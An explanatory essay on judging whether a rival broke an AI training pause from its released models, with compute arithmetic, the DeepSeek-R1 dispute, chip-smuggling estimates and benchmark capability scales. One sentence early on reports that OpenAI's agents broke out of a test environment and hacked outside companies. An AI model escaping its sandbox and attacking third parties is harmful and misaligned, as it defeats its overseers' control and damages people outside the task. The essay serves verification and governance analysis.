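# Released models and capability demonstrations as evidence that a rival broke an AI pause

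## What an AI pause would forbid and what a new model can show

An AI pause is an agreement between governments or companies to stop training more powerful AI models or to keep training below a set limit. A party that secretly breaks the agreement may gain a lead over those that keep it, so each party would watch the others. Some of the evidence would be public, such as the models a rival releases, the test scores it announces, and the proofs and programs its systems produce.

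Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of new models. A year later, a Chinese laboratory releases a model that performs far better than American analysts thought possible under the limit. The countries could just as well be swapped. American officials must decide whether the laboratory secretly carried out a forbidden training run or found a better way to train within the rules. If they accuse it wrongly, they may wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping. If they let a real violation pass, the violator keeps its lead and learns that nobody will object. How much they can conclude from the new model depends on what the two countries promised and on how closely a model's abilities follow the amount of computation behind it.

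### The state of the proposals in December 2026

No reciprocal pause is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI), as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The official wording from both capitals, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), covers an exchange of views and the incident channel but does not mention limits on training.

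At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

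Much of the push for something stronger has come from inside the AI industry. On July 21, 2026, the American developer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training and that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier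 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), stressed that the signers want mechanisms for later use and are not calling for a change of speed now.

One of the signers was Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

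People who disagree about the right speed for AI development mostly agree that a deal needs verification. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to confirm that the others had stopped. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein 2026) quotes this passage and the company's reason for pessimism, which is that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos". In the September essay, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators within each company, with the access of an employee. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists narrower claims that a checker could test, such as that a given set of chips only runs finished models and trains no new ones. It comes from Amodo, a hardware firm that builds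 verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter. A cheater could evade such checks by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

Evaluators and chip monitors also need a rival's cooperation. Governments can study a rival's released model without that cooperation, so they would rely on this evidence wherever inspections are missing or mistrusted.

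### Training compute

Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. In the second, post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples, or has it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever led to success. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

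A finished model uses computation each time it answers, called inference compute, which is separate from the computation used to train it. A developer can often raise a test score by using more inference compute, either letting the model reason for longer or having it try a problem many times. Outsiders can examine a model most closely when it has open weights, meaning that the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download. Other models are available only through a website or a programming interface.

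For pre-training, a simple rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many recent models send each token through just part of the network. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

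An outsider needs both the parameter count and the number of training tokens to use the rule. Publishing a model's weights reveals the parameter count but not the number of tokens, and a developer that keeps its weights private need not reveal either. The rule also leaves out post-training, abandoned runs, and the computation another model used to write any of the training text. Negotiators would have to decide whether those count towards a limit.

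### What a new model proves under different promises

"Pause" and "pacing" can refer to quite different promises. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. The most important difference for evidence is whether the parties limit what models can do, how much computation goes into training them, or how fast the field advances.

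A capability limit is an agreement not to build, or not to release, a model that can do certain things. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed an early version, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test triggers a pause. Under this kind of limit, a demonstration can itself be the breach. If the parties have ruled out models that can break into well-defended networks, and a rival's model does so in front of witnesses, nobody needs to estimate its training compute to establish that the rival broke the agreement.

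The rival may still argue that engineers helped the model, or that it succeeds only with an enormous amount of inference compute, which the agreement did not provide for. A rule against release does not cover a filmed demonstration of an unreleased system. A developer can also breach the agreement by accident, because nobody can reliably predict when a model in training will acquire a dangerous skill. In that case the demonstration proves a breach but does not show that the developer acted in bad faith.

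Some capability limits are conditional, which weakens the evidence further. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a rule under which a company may deploy a model if it can convince auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape control. Under that rule, showing that a model has a dangerous skill does not by itself prove a violation, and the parties must argue over whether the company's safety case is good enough. Westover expects safety cases to be confusing and controversial, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

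The most detailed proposal to limit training compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have been illegal to train, although the draft lets people keep using current models.

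Under this sort of rule, the forbidden act is a training run in a data centre, perhaps months before anyone outside sees the resulting model. The released model is only indirect evidence of that act. One would expect a very capable model after a hidden training run, but also after a good year of lawful research.

The draft treaty partly rules out that innocent explanation. Scher and colleagues point out that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities improve through better algorithms, so they would restrict research on algorithms too, and inspectors would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence of illegal research. A surprisingly strong model would then be evidence of either too much compute or forbidden research, without showing which. But a laboratory might have made its discovery before the agreement began and kept it unpublished, in which case outsiders would see a sudden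 jump although nobody had done any new research. The same model might also be legal under a treaty that limited compute but not research, which would be much easier to negotiate.

The third possibility is to limit the pace of progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. One method is the waiting period Amodei favours, perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a markedly stronger new model to improve its successors. Another is a cap on the share of a company's computers used to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by roughly a year the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI.

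Judging that a new model came too early under such a rule requires knowing when it should have arrived, and a single model is only one data point on a disputed trend. According to a 2026 report on automated AI research by the think tank IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also reports that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every seven months, while Goldstein quotes Anthropic as putting the doubling time for its own models at about four months. Over a year, task length would grow about 3.3 times at the slower rate and 8 times at the faster one. A rival's model that handled tasks five times as long as last year's would therefore look suspiciously early if the seven-month estimate is right, but a little late if the four-month estimate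 is.

Violations may also be small. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period, and Lifland estimates that observing it throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. No one could detect so small a violation from released models. A laboratory that ignored Larsen and Dean's cap would make a much larger difference, but even a year's difference is hard to establish when analysts disagree about the trend.

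### One score and two unknown causes

The hardest version of the problem, and the one most relevant to the existing treaty draft, arises under a limit on training compute. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and end up with models of very different quality, because one has better algorithms or better data. Algorithmic efficiency measures this difference: it is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, compared with some reference date. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

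effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Test scores reflect the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. In the example of the Chinese laboratory, suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and efficiency is set at 1 on the day the agreement began. A year later, American analysts find that the new model performs as well as one that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train on that first day. If efficiency has not changed, the laboratory used four times the permitted compute. If it has doubled, the laboratory used twice the permitted amount. If it has risen more than fourfold, the laboratory stayed within the limit.

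More careful testing can narrow the estimate of effective compute, say from between 2 and 8 × 10^24 to very close to 4 × 10^24, but it can't show how that number splits into its two factors. To decide between these cases, the analysts need separate information about one of the factors.

Outsiders could try to set an upper bound on the laboratory's efficiency gains. Scher and colleagues cite a historical average of about threefold a year, and at that rate the laboratory must have used at least 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a narrow violation. But they also cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. With a discovery of that size, the laboratory would have needed little more than half of the permitted compute. Outsiders do not know whether it made such a discovery, so they cannot tell whether it broke the limit.

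Past averages may also be a poor guide under a pause. Developers who cannot train larger models have a strong reason to put their best researchers on efficiency. Amodei wrote in the September essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. If AI systems can find efficiency gains for their developers, an analyst has less reason to rule out a large jump in capability without a breach of the pause.

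Inference compute and distillation can also raise a score without a larger training run. Analysts with access to the model can control for inference compute by giving every model the same amount, but they cannot if they have only a score from a press release. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Much of the computation behind the student's abilities then took place in the teacher's training run, possibly in another country and before the agreement, so the student looks remarkably efficient if analysts count only its own training compute.

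## How DeepSeek-R1 was read in 2025 and afterwards

No government has yet had to judge a rival's new model under an AI pause. The nearest precedent is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It performed about as well as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time. Some American executives and politicians concluded that DeepSeek had secretly used chips it should not have had. Others thought the company had found cheaper methods or had copied American models.

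The alleged breach was of US export controls, so the case is only analogous to a pause dispute. The controls restrict which chips companies may sell to China, but they do not limit how much computation a Chinese company may use for training, and DeepSeek had not promised to use less. Analysts still had to work out how much of the model's ability came from hardware and how much from method, as they would under a compute limit.

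### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek is an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. In December 2024, DeepSeek published the weights of a language model called V3 and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the training in unusual detail. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips, which the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

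DeepSeek measured V3's training in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The company added that this figure covers only the final training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments.

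On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, also with open weights. R1 is V3 with different and much longer post-training. DeepSeek gave the base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and reinforced whatever led to a correct answer, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In a first version called R1-Zero, this alone raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave scores for both o1 and the finished R1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six of them, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1.

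A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by 16.9% and the Nasdaq index by 3.1%, The Express Tribune reported. The "$6 million" in the headlines was the rounded cost of V3's final training, but many people took it for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI.

Much of the argument that followed was about which chips DeepSeek could lawfully own. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain levels of processing power and connection speed. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that Nvidia developed the H800, a degraded version of its H100, to comply with those rules. The two chips compute equally fast, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted the H800 as well, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Chinese company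 could therefore lawfully own H800s if it had bought them in time, but it could get H100s only by getting around the controls.

### Incompatible explanations of the same model

The accusation that DeepSeek had hidden chips came from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. He said in a television interview that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of US export controls. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes him calling this an "understanding", but the Express Tribune wrote that he had "confirmed" the use of banned chips. Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the rules, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

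Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) published a more careful count, *DeepSeek Debates*, on January 31. They estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but warned that this "is not the same as 50,000 H100". The generation also includes the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. They believed that about 10,000 of the chips were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. If so, Wang had overstated the number of banned chips fivefold, though 10,000 H100s would still point to a substantial breach.

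Even the larger number is compatible with DeepSeek's account of V3, since a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, kept them in several places, and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. They mainly disputed the $6 million headline figure, estimating that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. CSIS likewise pointed to hundreds of experiments that the V3 figure leaves out. This additional spending matters a great deal to an investor who wants to know what a rival to OpenAI costs, but it would hardly matter under a pause that limited the size of each training run, because the experiments would be separate and much smaller runs.

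Other commentators accepted DeepSeek's account and blamed the export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to do more with less. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reported that DeepSeek's founder decided to work on new model structures because advanced chips were hard to get in China. This explanation is incompatible with Wang's, because if DeepSeek had secretly had all the H100s it wanted, its success would not show what engineers can do without them. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, found "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed, but rejected the conclusion that high-performance AI does not need large numbers of advanced chips.

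Anyone can inspect the evidence that DeepSeek's efficiency was real. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* called efficiency "the real change". *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, because the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each one. Llama 405B, an open model from Meta that uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion. V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits. Epoch AI noted that another Meta model, Llama 3 70B, had taken about twice as much training compute as V3 and did considerably worse on benchmarks. It attributed the difference to architectural improvements in V3 that Llama lacks.

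Some of DeepSeek's engineering also suits the H800 in particular. For example, the company avoided a common technique that splits each layer of a model across several chips, because the technique is inefficient when the links between chips are slow. This is only modest evidence that DeepSeek trained on H800s, since a developer with a hidden cluster of H100s could have run the same software.

Dario Amodei thought DeepSeek's results needed little explanation. His essay of January 29, quoted in Willison's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), describes a field that constantly comes up with ideas, large and small, for more efficient training. In another passage, reproduced in Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's model came close to American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less. He told ChinaTalk that costs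 usually fall roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of about 2.2 after 7 months (4^(7/12)) and about 3.2 after 10 months, so a developer that merely kept up with the field would have needed roughly a third to a half of the original budget.

Amodei had an interest in how R1 was read. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he was campaigning for tighter export controls, which would have lost support if people had believed that chips no longer mattered. In the same interview, he accepted as probably well sourced the estimate that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s, and said that these must have been smuggled or bought through a shell company abroad. So he thought it likely that someone had broken the rules, but also thought that the model was about what one would expect. Most people in January 2025 tried to work out whether DeepSeek had cheated from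 how surprising its model was, although the two questions are separate.

The last explanation was distillation. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Amodei had not examined the evidence and would not vouch for it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base version of V3 only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Even if this is true, some of those web pages may contain text that a chatbot wrote. Distillation would explain some of V3's apparent efficiency, but it would not breach the chip controls.

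### The arithmetic of V3's training

Outsiders could at least check whether DeepSeek's numbers fitted together. The rule of thumb for pre-training gives

6 × (37 × 10^9 active parameters) × (14.8 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, or 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip must have performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have had a utilisation, or useful share of peak speed, of about 35%. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training in a separate analysis of AI companies' research spending, so V3 is at the upper end of that range.

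Published figures for V3's utilisation differ because analysts count the operations differently or compare them with a different peak speed:

| Training compute | Peak speed per chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (rule of thumb) | 9.89 × 10^14 per second (16-bit) | 35% |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (rule of thumb) | 1.5 × 10^15 per second (8-bit, a slower model of H800) | 23% |
| 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP (250 billion per token) | 9.89 × 10^14 per second (16-bit) | 39% |

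The middle row is Epoch AI's calculation from early 2025. Epoch found the result so unspectacular that it wondered instead why V3 had cost so much. It saw no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting and called the suspicion implausible.

The last row agrees with figures that DeepSeek published later. Zhao and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the cluster had processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, at 38.9% utilisation by the stricter of two ways of counting. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, and 2,048 chips running for that long use 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what the company had reported in December 2024.

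This check can show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. It could have exposed a crude lie. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth as many GPU-hours, each chip would have needed to perform 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second, well above its peak even with 8-bit numbers. But if DeepSeek had really trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens with twice the reported GPU-hours, and then halved both numbers in its report, the calculated utilisation would have been the same. Of the three numbers in the calculation, outsiders can confirm only the parameter count, because the weights are public. The other two come from DeepSeek, as do the later figures that match them so well.

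### V3 under a compute limit

If a pause had been in force in 2024 and DeepSeek's numbers are right, V3 would have been lawful under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because it used 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of that limit. It would have clearly breached the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose, and DeepSeek's own report would have been enough to prove the breach without anyone testing the model.

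A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters reaches the lower limit of 10^24 FLOP at about 4.5 trillion training tokens, and the higher limit of 10^25 at about 45 trillion. To argue that V3 was legal under the lower limit, DeepSeek would have had to claim that it used less than a third of the tokens it reported. An accuser would have had to show that DeepSeek used three times as many tokens as it reported to prove that V3 broke the higher limit. A factor of three is small in this field, since efficiency gains alone produce it in under ten months at the fourfold annual improvement that Amodei described.

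Adding the later training that turned V3 into R1 does not change the conclusion under either limit. In early 2025 DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computation this training took, so Epoch AI estimated it from the published method. Its estimate for the first round of reinforcement learning was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch suggested doubling that for a cautious estimate that allows for a second round, which brings the total for R1 to about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

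V3's reported training compute also leaves out the training of another model that V3 relied on. During post-training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by training it on outputs from an early model of the R1 series. DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU-hours for this stage, far too few to include training the model that produced those outputs. DeepSeek disclosed the procedure in the V3 report.

### Two verdicts in April 2025

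In the spring of 2025, two American bodies published conclusions within two days of each other. The first was the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dated April 16, the committee announced that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by getting around export controls. It also stated, without hedging, that DeepSeek had trained on material unlawfully taken from American models.

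According to Claims Journal (2025), the chip count came from SemiAnalysis, which had published Patel and colleagues' estimate in January. It was a specialist's estimate of what DeepSeek owned and was not based on R1's answers or weights. If the January breakdown still roughly held, most of the chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

Later accounts soon dropped the hedges. Eight days later, Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025) wrote in *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* that the report highlighted DeepSeek's use of export-controlled chips. The next day, the House Select Committee on the CCP itself wrote in *The Select* (2025) that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. A later report by the committee says that the 2025 investigation "revealed" training on restricted chips.

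The phrase "restricted chips" is also ambiguous, because the H800 was legal to export until October 2023 and restricted afterwards. DeepSeek could have bought all its H800s lawfully and still have trained V3 on chips that were restricted by 2024. A pause agreement would have the same problem if its limit changed over time, since an accuser could describe a run that was legal when it began as above the limit.

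The second assessment, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 18, 2025), was much more cautious. It reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, and it could not independently confirm that the company had used 2,048 H800s. It did calculate that DeepSeek's methods would make the reported efficiency possible on that hardware, and the arithmetic above can't show much more than that.

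The analysts also explained why it is hard to infer from a result what hardware produced it. To be confident, investigators would have to buy the same chips, rebuild DeepSeek's low-level software and see whether training sped up by a factor of about 45, as claimed. That would be slow and expensive, and a cheaper simulation could not settle the question. Even a successful rebuild would prove only that DeepSeek could have done what it described, and the company might still have used other chips. The analysts recommended looking instead at a suspect's power consumption, materials and staffing, which are all sources of evidence outside the model.

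The University of Virginia analysts were less cautious about distillation, and thought it likely that DeepSeek had used it. They inferred this mainly from motive and opportunity, because the method is widely available and saves a developer from paying people to write and rate answers. They could not tell whether anyone had stolen model weights, but thought it unlikely because they saw none of the secondary signs they would expect after a theft.

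The committee's and the university's findings were compatible. The university had found no evidence of a violation in the technical record, and the committee had an estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock that technical analysis of R1 could neither confirm nor refute. A government that received both documents during a pause would have had to decide how far to trust the estimate, which would have depended much more on its sources than on anything about AI.

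### Peer review, replications and Nvidia's records

In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which included the information missing in January. According to the paper's cost table, as given in the online summary *DeepSeek R1*, training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, creating data for fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000.

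DeepSeek's new figures made it possible to check outside estimates. Epoch AI had put the cost at about $1 million, 3.4 times the reported figure. It had warned that its biggest uncertainty was how many answers the model produced for each training step. It had assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but DeepSeek now reported 512. Although Epoch worked in good faith from open weights and a detailed paper, its estimate was off by about the same factor that separates V3's training compute from a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

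ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* went too far in judging that the company "appears vindicated" by the peer review. Referees can ask for missing details and object to claims that do not follow from the results, which improved the published paper, but they do not visit data centres or read power bills. The $294,000 training cost is DeepSeek's own figure, and it covers only the step from V3 to R1, which used about 5% of the two models' combined GPU-hours.

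Within weeks of R1's release, a Berkeley project called TinyZero reproduced the R1-Zero method on a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a public reconstruction called Open R1. These projects support the efficiency explanation because they show that the method works for other researchers and does not need a huge cluster. But they did not repeat V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which used nearly all of the reported computation, so they do not rule out the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 hidden H100s.

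In a letter of January 28, 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) described Nvidia records, obtained by the committee, which showed that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s. According to the letter, this help let DeepSeek get close to frontier performance from a chip that was meant, under US policy, to hold it back. This account combines the failed-controls and efficiency explanations, and it comes from the same committee that had accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips.

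The records are good evidence that DeepSeek worked hard on H800 efficiency with expert help, but weaker evidence than they look of how much computation it used. The letter quotes an internal Nvidia report that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Those words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's own December 2024 report, and the letter's phrase about "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" is in that report's introduction. Nvidia's employees seem to have been repeating what DeepSeek had published, so the records do not add an independent measurement of the GPU hours.

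### Blackwell chips and the smuggling estimate

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries where their sale was legal, and after the equipment passed inspection, people took it apart and shipped it to China.

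In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made the same accusation, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

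DeepSeek had not yet released the model when the official spoke, so the evidence, whatever it was, did not come from testing the finished product. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, the official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces that might reveal the use of American chips, and to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips. If American intelligence was right about the traces, a search of the released model would have found none, and that result would have been weak evidence that DeepSeek had not used American chips.

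The claim supports the hidden-chips explanation for the newer model but is only weak evidence in the dispute about R1. DeepSeek had finished training V3 by December 2024 without Blackwells, and the Blackwell diversions alleged in the largest US indictment began in April 2025. The claim makes it more believable that DeepSeek would use smuggled chips when it could get them, but it does not show that Wang was right about the H100s.

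Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the broadest evidence on smuggling, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing power of one H100. The middle estimate is about a third of all AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first began with the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and got a middle value of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips a typical dealer sells, which gave a middle value of about 700,000.

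The two roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch's range for the detection rate runs from 10% to 80%. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of the chips in the first count, and the Megaspeed allegation rests on journalism and has not led to a conviction. The estimate also covers all of China, so it makes large hidden clusters there more plausible but doesn't show that DeepSeek had any of the chips.

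Epoch estimates smuggled chips for 2024, when DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, at 159,000 H100-equivalents. The whole V3 cluster would have been little more than 1% of that, so a shortage of smuggled chips would not have stopped DeepSeek from training a much larger model. At the speed its chips reached in V3's training, the 10,000 H100s that Patel and colleagues credited it with could have passed 10^25 FLOP in 34 days, and the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek itself reported could have done so in about five and a half months.

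## Estimating training compute from test results

DeepSeek published V3's parameter count and number of training tokens, so outsiders could calculate its training compute directly. A developer suspected of breaking a pause would probably disclose less. If it offered its model only through a website, foreign analysts would have little evidence beyond the model's test results. They could still estimate its training compute by placing the model on a common scale of capability, working out how much compute a known training method would need to reach that point, and dividing by the rival's assumed algorithmic efficiency. Each step adds uncertainty, and the division usually adds the most.

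### A common scale of capability

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is usually informative for only a few years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Two models released years apart may have no informative benchmark in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. They assumed that

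score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (machine-learning problems solved by writing code) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and more steeply, from 25% to 72%, on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but only over a narrow range. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

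Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test, as long as enough models overlap on enough benchmarks. The calculation uses only scores, not release dates or training compute, so analysts can compare the resulting scale with training compute without circular reasoning.

Epoch AI now maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it scores every other model relative to those two.

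A single number is a crude summary of what a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. A hidden training run devoted to hacking, for instance, might produce a model with an unremarkable score.

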